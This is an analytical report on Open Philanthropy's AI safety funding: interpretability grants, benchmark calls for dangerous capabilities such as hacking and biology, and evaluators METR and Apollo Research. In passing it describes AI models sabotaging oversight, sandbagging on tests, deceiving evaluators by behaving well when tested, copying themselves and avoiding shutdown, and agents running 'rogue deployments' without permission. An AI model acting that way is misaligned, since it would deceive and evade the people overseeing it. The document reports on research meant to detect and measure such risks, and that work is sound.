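The five interpretability researchers on the March 2024 list were all at universities: David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If all 23 people on the list had received equal amounts, these five would have shared about $3.4 million. Only two of the 23 were listed for work on measuring and forecasting risks, the direction closest to evaluations, so the call can't explain much of the later growth in dangerous-capability testing.

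Open Philanthropy also made separate grants for interpretability research. Bau's university later received $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records another grant, of $737,000 over two years, for Atticus Geiger's group to do research, write course materials and mentor newcomers.

### Whether the grantees changed topic

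Bau's publications were about interpretability both before and after the call. *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau and colleagues, matched individual neurons in image networks with concepts that people recognise. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which he posted with Kevin Meng and others in February 2022, traced where a language model stores a fact and then changed it. Olah had listed the storage of facts as a question of particular interest. The paper appeared after the application deadline but two months before the awards, so Bau was publishing on this question before the grant could have paid for anything. His later papers, such as *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), continue in the same direction. The grant may have paid for more students or computing, but it did not bring him to the topic.

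Fong had also been working on interpretability for years. In 2017 she and Andrea Vedaldi published a method for finding the part of an image that a classifier relies on. After the award she co-authored *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), a study of what users of a bird-identification app wanted from explanations. This is still research on explaining models, but it is very different from reverse-engineering their parameters, so the call doesn't seem to have moved her into Circuits research.

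Grosse's work did change. He was best known for research on how networks learn, including K-FAC, a method for training them faster that he and James Martens published in 2015. In 2023 he led *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which estimates which training examples contributed most to a model's answer. The grant may have moved him towards interpretability, but so may his earlier research and his collaboration with Anthropic. The method built on the mathematics of K-FAC, and most of his co-authors worked at Anthropic, which supplied the large models. We can't tell from the papers which influence mattered most.

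Three careers are too few to settle the question, and a few papers show only part of a laboratory's output. But a grant would probably matter least to established professors, who already had salaries, students and a research area. MacDiarmid and Wang had no institution to support them and may have depended on the money far more. By 2024, MacDiarmid was at Anthropic, publishing on ways to detect hidden bad behaviour from a model's activations.

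### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy did not issue another broad call for alignment research for three years. Cotra, who had managed its technical safety grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI progress. Berger writes that Peter Favaloro took over late that year, after a failed search for a senior outside hire. The gap is hard to use for measuring what grants do, because Berger blames it on disappointment with earlier technical grants as well as on staffing. A staffing shortage alone would have held back money for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Berger doesn't name the grants that disappointed, but the 2022 awards were among the earlier technical grants.

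The new call was much larger. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), Favaloro's team expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from computing to a new research organisation. Applying was also easier, since a researcher could begin with a 300-word expression of interest and expect an answer within two weeks.

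The team listed 21 research areas. It starred its eight favourites and put a dagger beside three for which it would have a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those three. It admitted that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew.

Interpretability came out of this with plenty of space but little enthusiasm. Seven of the 21 areas were under "model transparency", the heading for research on a model's internals. Only one of the seven had a star, compared with seven of the other 14. The stars went mostly to research on misbehaviour, such as tests of whether people could contain an AI that was secretly trying to sabotage them. (One starred area outside the heading, on estimating the probability of rare bad outputs, also uses a model's internals.)

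The starred interpretability topic was the practical use of "white-box" methods, which look inside a model, while "black-box" methods use only its inputs and outputs. Open Philanthropy (2025) required applicants to compare their method with the strongest alternatives of both kinds. It had reason to require this, because Durmus and colleagues had found that adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder reduced a model's bias no more than wording prompts well.

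In his 2021 text, Olah welcomed almost any real progress towards understanding a neural network, because he expected uses to follow. By 2025, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to show those uses or find out why current methods failed.

Open Philanthropy also wanted research that diversified beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called "currently the most widely studied approach" to finding features. It listed their known problems: they leave persistent errors that seem to matter, may miss features that are active most of the time, and often split one general concept into many narrow ones. Applicants had to say which limitation they would address, and proposals for small modifications were less likely to be funded.

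This is a fairly clear case of a funder steering research, because Open Philanthropy was asking for something different from what researchers were already doing. But if interpretability researchers did move away from sparse autoencoders after 2025, the call would be only part of the reason, because researchers it cited had already found nearly every weakness it listed.

The only topic marked with a dagger in this group was designing new models that are easier to interpret. In 2021, Olah had been open to such models if they performed as well as ordinary ones and were as easy to train. Open Philanthropy now thought the idea had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and added that its staff might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones.

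### From $46 million to $157 million

Coefficient Giving says that the call helped it more than triple its technical safety giving between 2024 and 2025, and that a quicker approval process let the team move faster. It reports making more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. But the $40 million planned for the call can't account for the whole $111 million increase, so the team either spent far more than planned through the call or gave much of the money in other ways.

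The $157 million given in 2025 also covers every kind of technical safety research, so interpretability's share can only be guessed. If the money had been divided in proportion to the number of research areas in the call, model transparency would have received a third, or about $52 million. Counting only the starred areas, its share would have been an eighth, or about $20 million. The real figure could lie outside this range, because it depended on who applied and how good they were. In 2024, benchmarks for AI agents received about $25 million, so interpretability received at most about $21 million, the amount left for all other research.

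Berger thought the field was now short of funding and talent, not research directions, because better models had made ideas about safety easier to test by experiment. This is plausible for research on deception or sabotage, where researchers can study behavior in more capable models that weaker models didn't show.

It fits interpretability less well. In its guide to the call, Open Philanthropy expected current methods to fail at many of the practical goals it set for them, because their explanations were not faithful enough to what models do. That is a shortage of ideas, while money was becoming easier to find. Goodfire raised its $50 million in the same month that applications closed.

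Grants could relieve the shortage of talent only slowly. An experienced interpretability researcher who accepts a grant-funded university post may be turning down a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In that case, the grant changes the researcher's employer and perhaps the problems they study, but does not add anyone to the field. Open Philanthropy knew it was competing with industry for the same people, and it encouraged researchers to apply for funding to start a university laboratory even if they thought they might go into industry instead.

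## Open Philanthropy's calls for benchmarks and capability tests in 2023 and 2025

Open Philanthropy funded very little testing of dangerous capabilities through its 2021 alignment call. In November 2023 it opened a separate call for harder tests of AI agents, and later spent about $25 million on them. Governments and AI companies adopted some of the new tests within months, but the best-known group among the grantees had published its benchmark before the call opened.

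### Why the old tests settled nothing

Cotra (2023) announced Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks on 10 November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, along with a smaller call for other research on the effects of language models. She wrote that some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at nearly every task within decades, while others thought people had overstated what the models could do.

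Existing benchmarks were little help in resolving disagreements about whether AI would cause human extinction, because people on both sides expected similar scores. Open Philanthropy cited a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which the most worried third of participants gave a median chance of 7.5% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. Both groups expected the best models to score about 87% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 2030.

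A follow-up study found that the two groups did disagree about whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median probability was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics said such a finding would make them more concerned. Open Philanthropy wanted more tests of this kind, where the result would matter to people who disagreed.

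Open Philanthropy limited the call to agents. An agent is a language model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as opening a web page or running code, and returns the results to the model. Applicants had to produce a set of tasks and at least one agent's scores on them. Open Philanthropy would not fund projects that mainly aimed to build better agents. It also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it wanted to know how well an agent performs when it doesn't refuse.

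Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on what it called the "three Cs":

- **Construct validity** means that a test measures what it claims to measure. Nobody knows how much real work a chess-playing model could do, so Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from actual jobs.
- **Consequential tasks** are ones where success would matter a great deal. The hardest tasks had to take a typical professional at least a few hours. An extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.
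- **A continuous scale** lets scores rise gradually as models improve. In one phishing test, an agent built on GPT-4 researched its target and wrote a reasonable email, but made an unconvincing web page. Partial credit would record that progress, and a pass-or-fail score would not.

In return, Open Philanthropy allowed tests to be expensive, need human graders and contain only ten or twenty tasks. These terms were unusual for academics, who generally want other laboratories to be able to run their benchmarks cheaply.

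The grants were also large for the field, at $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. Anthropic offered grantees free use of its latest public model, so it subsidised some of the research that Open Philanthropy is credited with funding. OpenAI agreed only to consider raising usage limits, and grantees still had to pay for its models out of their grants.

### Seventeen grants

Open Philanthropy closed the call on 26 July 2024, after committing $25 million. It had closed the companion call in May after committing only $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving. Most of the individual awards appear on the websites of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* is typical, listing the recipient, sum and date, with a few sentences on the purpose.

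| Recipient | What the benchmark tests | Amount | Award date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology research | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Percy Liang) | Hacking | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Not given | Good Ventures |
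| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | January 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Research Group | AI research | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for AI research | $880,000 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research | $863,143 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | AI research | $756,396 | Not given | Good Ventures |
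| Matthew Kenney | AI research | $397,350 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Doing and checking science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Good Ventures |
| University of California, Berkeley | Software engineering | $739,866 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | Office work on the web | $547,452 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
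| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | Not given | Good Ventures |
| University of Minnesota | Legal work | $74,132 | Not given | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $19.2 million, so some awards are missing. The table also omits a further $265,000 that Kang received in April 2025, nine months after the call closed.

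About $10.5 million of the total, or 55%, went to tests of hacking and biology, the most obvious dangerous capabilities. Another $3.9 million went to tests of whether AI can do AI research, which worries some people because it could make AI progress much faster. The remaining quarter paid for tests of more ordinary skills, such as data science and legal work. These tests may be very informative about AI's effect on jobs, but counting the whole $25 million would overstate the funding for dangerous-capability evaluation.

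Some recipients already had ties to Open Philanthropy. Liang and Hashimoto had commented on a draft of the call. Liang had also received Open Philanthropy money in 2017 and another $1.5 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the grant record. The Algorithmic Research Group first received support in September 2023, two months before the call opened. These ties are not improper, but they make the selection effect harder to rule out.

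### Who used LAB-Bench and Cybench

Berger's claim that governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the benchmarks is easiest to check for two of the largest grants.

FutureHouse is a non-profit that wants to build AI systems that can do science. In July 2024, four months after its grant, it published LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology, covering skills such as reading figures, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse released 80% of the questions and kept the rest private to detect models that had trained on the public ones. LAB-Bench does not suit a call about agents well, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question without taking any action.

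Liang's group at Stanford published Cybench in August 2024. It consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each requiring an agent to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The group also divided tasks into smaller steps so an agent could get credit for partial progress.

Open Philanthropy says that the British and American AI safety institutes used both Cybench and LAB-Bench to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes' joint report on o1 supports this for Cybench, on which o1 solved 45% of the tasks and the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. OpenAI also adapted 108 LAB-Bench questions on laboratory protocols for its own tests of o1, removing the answer choices to make them harder. Anthropic reported Cybench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. This evidence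 supports Berger's claim, at least for the two benchmarks.

The third example is more puzzling. Open Philanthropy lists METR's tasks among the benchmarks funded through the call, but Cotra had said at the outset that METR, then called ARC Evals, could not apply. Her husband, Paul Christiano, ran its parent organisation. He later left, and Cotra eventually joined METR. Open Philanthropy may have relaxed the rule, or it may have paid other people to write tasks for METR. Either way, METR's success is poor evidence of what the call achieved.

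A government's use of a benchmark also does not show that the benchmark changed any decision. The institutes and companies ran many tests of their own, and neither LAB-Bench nor Cybench could show by itself that a model was dangerous. Cybench does not test whether an agent can discover serious unknown flaws in well-defended software, and LAB-Bench does not test whether a model can guide someone through a whole biology project. The two grants did give outsiders a common public way to compare models from different companies.

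### SWE-bench came first

Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton received $1,045,620 in May 2024 to develop a benchmark for software engineering. The group had already published one, SWE-bench, in October 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy announced the call. SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real software project and a bug report from one of its users, then runs the project's own tests to check the model's fix. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved about 2% of the 2,294 problems.

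SWE-bench already had most of what Open Philanthropy was about to ask for. Its tasks came from real work, and many were far beyond existing models. In April 2024, the group also released SWE-agent, a program that helps a language model solve these tasks. Both releases came before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can't have caused SWE-bench. It clearly went to a group that was already making progress.

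The grant may still have paid for useful later work, such as new versions or more students. But others were also willing to pay for improvements. In August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench problems after hiring software developers to check them. Without Open Philanthropy's million dollars, Narasimhan's group would probably have found at least some money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's role in Cybench is less certain. The award is dated July 2024 and the paper appeared in August, so the project must have begun before the award. Liang's group might have started without any promise of money. It might also have expected the grant or used what was left of the 2021 one, in which case Open Philanthropy deserves more credit than the dates suggest. BountyBench, which the group published in May 2025, is more likely to have come from the 2024 grant. It tests agents on real software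 flaws, including some that had earned their finders thousands of dollars.

Of these benchmarks, LAB-Bench comes closest to having begun with its grant. FutureHouse opened in November 2023, the same month as the call, so it had no earlier benchmark to build on. Open Philanthropy paid for the "creation" of biology benchmarks in March 2024, and the first one followed in July, though some of the planning must have come before the award. Even without the grant, FutureHouse would probably have written biology tests for its own use, because it had other wealthy backers, including Eric Schmidt, and needed some way to measure the AI scientists it was building. The grant most plausibly made the tests larger, earlier and more useful to outsiders.

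### Does measuring a skill speed it up?

If a public benchmark shows that AI agents are bad at hacking or programming, companies can use it to make them better. Cotra expected the benchmarks to bring superhuman AI closer, but she thought the benefits outweighed this risk. Good measurements, in her view, could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and let governments and companies tie precautions to what models could do.

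Before launching the call, she asked 47 experienced people in AI safety what they thought. She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", where one optimistic person goes ahead with something that most informed people would oppose. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports that of the 30 people who answered, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the plan, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven also said their first instinct was to feel torn.

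Commenters were more cautious than the totals suggested. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, said his answer depended on how much new agent research the money would pay for. He would have opposed a $5 million training run. Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good. He feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do when a model failed one.

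One reader pointed out a weakness in the survey. Cotra had chosen the respondents, told them she wanted to launch the call, and knew who had said what. She also influenced a lot of funding in their field. Some respondents may therefore have been reluctant to object. The result is still evidence that the people she asked did not strongly oppose the call, but an anonymous survey by someone else would have been more convincing.

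After the grants became public, the pseudonymous defun (2024) raised the objection again in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, pointing out that two of the recipients were developing agents themselves. Narasimhan described building autonomous systems as his research goal. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software. The critic also asked whether the sums were reasonable, since Epoch AI, a research organisation, was offering about $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark.

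In a November 2023 webinar, Open Philanthropy had addressed the concern that benchmarks could speed up AI development. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call with Cotra, expected grantees to put most of their effort into measurement. He thought that for most benchmarks, better governance and agreement about what AI can do were worth some acceleration. His slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that researchers could reduce some risks by keeping a benchmark private.

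However, measurement is hard to separate from development. Open Philanthropy required each grantee to test at least one agent, and a weak agent would make the underlying model look less capable than it was. In December 2024 Neubig's group published TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where agents do the jobs of engineers, managers and finance staff, which closely matches the purpose of the Carnegie Mellon grant. The group tested the agent OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin. So a grant for measurement probably helped a company's product somewhat, if only by showing where the product failed.

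The Princeton grant is a weaker example for the critics. SWE-bench became a standard target for companies building programming agents, which is the kind of acceleration the critics feared. But it did so without Open Philanthropy's money, so the funder can't be credited or blamed for the benchmark.

### Counting the grants in October 2024

By late 2024, some people worried that the benchmark call had taken up most of Open Philanthropy's safety budget. In October, one of them spent a few hours going through its public grants database, taking every grant for risks from advanced AI, removing the policy grants, and sorting the rest by subject, mostly from their titles. By this count, Open Philanthropy had given $28 million to technical safety so far that year, with 68% of it, or about $19 million, going to evaluations and benchmarks.

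Everything else had apparently collapsed:

| Year | Technical safety grants other than evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

That would be an 83% fall in two years. The 2024 figure seems to be based on Open Philanthropy continuing at the same rate for the rest of the year, since 32% of $28 million is only about $9 million.

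The count has several weaknesses. A grant's title may not reveal its purpose, and the person who did the count admitted that there were definitely errors. The database also records the full amount of a multi-year grant on its award date. The 2022 total is therefore high partly because Open Philanthropy made its awards from the 2021 alignment call in April 2022. Those awards came to around $15 million, which would be about a quarter of the year's total. Some recipients could still have been spending the money in 2024, when the database showed them receiving nothing.

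The funder's own figures for 2024 are much higher. Berger put technical safety spending at roughly $50 million, and Coefficient Giving later put it at $46 million. If about $25 million of that was for benchmarks, $21 million to $25 million was left for other research, around twice the projection. Part of the difference is probably grants that Open Philanthropy made or published after October, and part may be money from other donors, which the database generally leaves out. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 across all its causes.

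The two sources also define technical safety differently. The October count included training programmes and other ways of building up the field, while Berger was writing about research projects. Comparing his figure with the count's total for 2022 therefore gives only a rough estimate, a fall of 60% to 66%. The size of the fall is much less certain than the overall shift, in which Open Philanthropy moved its technical safety money towards evaluations and away from nearly everything else.

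Anthropic's interpretability team was still hiring in 2024, and the field was attracting new researchers, even though Open Philanthropy probably awarded less money for interpretability projects that year than in 2022. Older grants and fellowships may have helped, but new project grants can't explain much of the field's growth that year.

### What was wrong with the tests by 2025

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another call for capability evaluations, separate from its technical safety call of the same period. It offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant. Many companies had by then promised to take precautions once their models reached certain levels of ability, and keeping these promises depends on tests that can reliably measure those abilities. Open Philanthropy thought the tests were not ready for this.

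One problem with existing capability tests was that they were too easy. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but passing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

Models were also improving quickly on existing tests. On LAB-Bench, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories tested, only months after FutureHouse published the questions. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from under 2% to 25%, although OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the higher score and had access to the problems. Open Philanthropy had asked in 2023 for tasks that took a typical professional a few hours, but in 2025 it wanted tasks that would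 probably take world-class experts days or more.

The 2025 call also required new benchmarks to measure abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research or undermining human oversight. A proposal like the one for legal work, which had fitted the 2023 call's broader focus on AI capabilities, would have had little chance.

Researchers also didn't know how to interpret the scores. A model can do much better with different prompts, better tools or a little more training, so a low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Some models might even do badly on purpose. Open Philanthropy offered money for research on these effects and on predicting what future models could do. One such grant gave Hashimoto's group $1,922,145 over two years to develop measurements that depend less on things like the style of an answer, according to Good Ventures'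 *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*.

Finally, outside testers often had too little time with a model and too little access to it, and tighter security at the companies was likely to make this worse. Grants could not make a company let testers in, but Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for technical solutions, such as ways for a company to prove that it had run a test correctly without handing over the model. It said these would need significant breakthroughs.

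By 2025 governments were also influencing what Open Philanthropy asked for. It encouraged applicants to use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and took at least four of its research questions from the institute's list of priorities. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, commented on a draft of the call.

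## Founding grants for independent evaluators: METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research test AI models that other organisations build. METR began in 2022 and Apollo in 2023, when no law required AI companies to give outside testers access. Open Philanthropy provided much of Apollo's initial funding. It also supported METR's parent organisation, but METR's first very large award came through a group of general philanthropists. Comparing the two gives some idea of how far an independent evaluator could get with and without Open Philanthropy's funding.

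### METR's start inside ARC

Paul Christiano founded ARC as a small organisation for theoretical alignment research. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and set up a team to explore how outsiders could evaluate the most advanced models, according to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, which collects the team's own announcements. The team, called ARC Evals, worked largely apart from the rest of ARC.

Open Philanthropy was already funding some of ARC's work. It lists a first grant of $265,000 in March 2022. That November it added $1.25 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. Both grants were for general support, so ARC could have spent some of the money on Barnes's team, although Open Philanthropy's description of the second grant mentions only research on aligning AI with human interests. ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Future Fund but returned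 it after FTX went bankrupt.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made a grant specifically for ARC's evaluations team. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) lists the grant as $1,401,000, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's two grants to the whole of ARC. The project aimed in part to "create metrics that labs can make commitments around". The institute published this in July 2023, two months before Anthropic became the first company to adopt the idea, by committing to test its models for dangerous abilities.

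The early tests asked whether a model could survive on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. ARC Evals broke this down into smaller tasks and tested each in roughly the same way:

1. Researchers connected the model to a program that repeatedly asked for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, use a web browser and write out its reasoning.
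2. They gave it a task, such as installing the best available open-source language model on the server.
3. If the proposed action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. Otherwise they simulated the result. An email to a stranger, for example, went to a researcher, who replied in the stranger's place.
4. They noted where the model got stuck and made small changes to its instructions, to see whether a little help was enough.

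In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes argued that someone should check whether a potentially dangerous system is safe before a company builds it, and certainly before it gets access to the internet. Her team could not yet do that, and instead tested existing versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had not trained the models further to correct their weaknesses, so it might have underestimated what they could do. The team said it had not completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. METR later called this early work with companies informal and said it still had no formal agreements guaranteeing it access.

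The team released its first public report in August 2023. Barnes's *ARC Evals new report* describes the report's method for assessing whether AI agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The team tested four agents on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

### The order of money and results at METR

METR's *Updates* gives dates for most of the main events since 2023. The table sets them beside the known grants.

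| Date | Money | Results and events |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | $265,000 from Open Philanthropy to ARC | |
| During 2022 | | ARC hires Barnes and starts the evaluations team |
| November 2022 | $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy to ARC, over two years | |
| March 2023 | | The team reports its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| July 2023 (published) | $1.4 million from the Future of Life Institute for the team | |
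| August 2023 | | First public report |
| September 2023 | | The team announces its separation from ARC and sets out its idea of responsible scaling policies |
| December 2023 | | The team becomes METR and offers rewards for difficult test tasks |
| May 2024 | | METR recruits engineers for tests of AI research ability |
| October 2024 | About $17 million through the Audacious Project | |
| November 2024 | | RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks |
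| March 2025 | | Study of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete |
| July 2025 | | Trial of AI tools with experienced programmers |

METR became well known before it had much money. By October 2024, it had tested GPT-4 ahead of its release, and companies had adopted policies based on an idea it helped develop. The known grants up to then total less than $3 million, excluding the returned FTX money, and part of that total went to the rest of ARC. The list of grants is incomplete, but METR calls the Audacious award its "first institutional-scale funding".

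The Audacious Project, housed at TED, brings together wealthy donors such as MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation to support a few large projects a year. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* says that the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the American research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR would test whether AI systems could act autonomously, while RAND would focus mainly on how people might misuse them.

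METR's $17 million award probably increased total spending on AI safety by most of its value. A donor choosing between AI testing and coral reefs probably wouldn't have given the money to another AI safety group, whereas Open Philanthropy might have given less to other AI safety groups if it had funded the award itself. However, METR does not say which members of the donor group contributed, and some may already have been interested in AI.

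The award seems to have expanded work that was already under way. METR began recruiting for its AI research tests in May 2024, five months before it announced the award, and published RE-Bench a month after the announcement. RE-Bench gives people and AI agents the same research engineering problems and compares their performance over the same amount of time.

The study of task length also used tasks that METR had been collecting since before the award. The researchers measured how long skilled people took to do a wide range of computer tasks, then found the task length at which an AI model succeeded half the time. METR's *Why donate?* says that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR calls the result central to forecasts of when AI will transform the world. It has an interest in saying so, but forecasters of AI progress do use the result often.

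This kind of research is expensive because it needs people as well as models. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by humans for the study, and many tasks took hours. A group relying on small grants would have struggled to pay for so many attempts. The Audacious money, or the knowledge that it was coming, probably let METR run a larger study or run it sooner, though METR had begun the groundwork without it.

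### Why Open Philanthropy is not among METR's named donors

METR names more than a dozen donors, including individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also mentions recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from several donors. The list does not include Open Philanthropy, but it ends with "many others".

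People who follow AI safety funding have attributed this to conflicts of interest. Christiano ran ARC, and his wife, Ajeya Cotra, managed technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Some say Open Philanthropy could not fund METR, while others say METR and ARC avoided asking.

The explanation fits 2023 well. Open Philanthropy excluded ARC Evals from its call for benchmark proposals that November, although the team was an obvious candidate because it was already writing difficult tests for AI agents.

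But the conflict did not make a grant impossible. Open Philanthropy made both its 2022 grants to ARC while Christiano was running it, and it made the second after Barnes had started testing models. Being married to a grantee's director is a bigger problem for the person in charge of the grants than for a colleague, and Open Philanthropy could have asked someone else to make the decision.

There is good evidence that conflicts of interest limited Open Philanthropy's funding in 2023, but for 2025 they are only one possible reason. METR separated from ARC at the end of 2023, Christiano joined the American government in April 2024, and Cotra decided that year to stop managing the grants. If her marriage to Christiano had been the only obstacle, Open Philanthropy could have become a major donor in 2025. METR may no longer have needed the money, or it may have preferred donors with fewer ties to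 the companies it tested, since Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Cotra's later move to METR also created a new conflict.

Open Philanthropy could also influence the team through advice, which a list of grants would not show. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, advised ARC Evals while the team was working out its ideas about safety standards for companies. Some critics think that Open Philanthropy's leaders steered talented people towards this approach and away from more direct advocacy. Karnofsky's advice is a reason to take that criticism seriously, though Barnes had been working on a test for dangerous models before the standards existed.

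Open Philanthropy's absence may have hurt organisations that it did not want to fund, since they had less money to apply for if METR and ARC took a large share of what other donors had available. This is plausible for 2023, when METR needed money from the same small group of donors as everyone else. It applies much less to the Audacious award, because those donors would probably not have funded the other organisations anyway.

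### METR's rules on company money

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does not charge them for assessing their models or reviewing their own assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under EU law.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. In 2025 it was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made "by or at the direction of" people who work at these companies.

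An employee who owns shares in an AI company may gain if METR publishes a reassuring report about that company. A single small donor could not influence METR much, but under the old rule, people with such an interest could together have provided almost half its budget. The new rule removes this problem but reduces METR's potential funding, because many of the people who worry about AI and can afford to give large sums work at these companies.

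METR's published ban covers employees but doesn't mention shareholders. Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to METR, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that his investment affected METR's work, but his case shows how hard it is for an evaluator to find rich donors who care about AI safety and own no part of an AI company.

METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used $600,000 worth of free credits before anyone noticed. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to ARC was worth $625,000 a year. The comparison exaggerates the companies' generosity, since running a model costs them less than they charge for it, but METR would have to raise considerably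 more money if it paid the normal price.

Access to unreleased models matters even more, and METR can't buy it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

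The companies took part voluntarily and could refuse next time, so METR has a reason to avoid offending them unnecessarily, whoever pays its staff. But its dependence on access did not stop METR from publishing the unflattering finding that company agents might go rogue.

Donations still matter, mainly because they fund salaries. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and in 2025 it told potential donors that its biggest constraint was finding excellent new staff, partly because of the pay those companies offered. Without donors, METR would have to charge the companies it assesses or do much less.

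### Apollo's first grants

Apollo's founders announced the organisation on 30 May 2023, with Marius Hobbhahn as chief executive and Lee Sharkey, who came from the AI safety company Conjecture, as chief strategy officer. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs, dated June 2023. The announcement came slightly before that date, but founders usually know about a large grant before it is official, so the order is weak evidence about whether the grant led to the launch.

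Open Philanthropy expected Apollo to study how to tell whether AI models are safe, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive". A deceptive model can behave well whenever it detects a test, so an evaluator would want to check its internal computations as well as its answers. Sharkey had already worked on interpretability at Conjecture, where he and colleagues published early results on sparse autoencoders in December 2022.

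Apollo also received regrants through Manifund, an online funding platform that gives chosen people budgets to award on their own judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported Apollo as well, and the AI Safety Fund, to which several AI companies contribute, later gave it a grant.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round for the second half of 2023, six recommenders each stated how valuable additional money would be for every applicant. They then took turns distributing the money through an algorithm (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A recommender can rate an applicant's first $500,000 as very valuable and its next $500,000 as much less so. A group that already has a large grant from Open Philanthropy may therefore get less, which would be a small case of crowding out.

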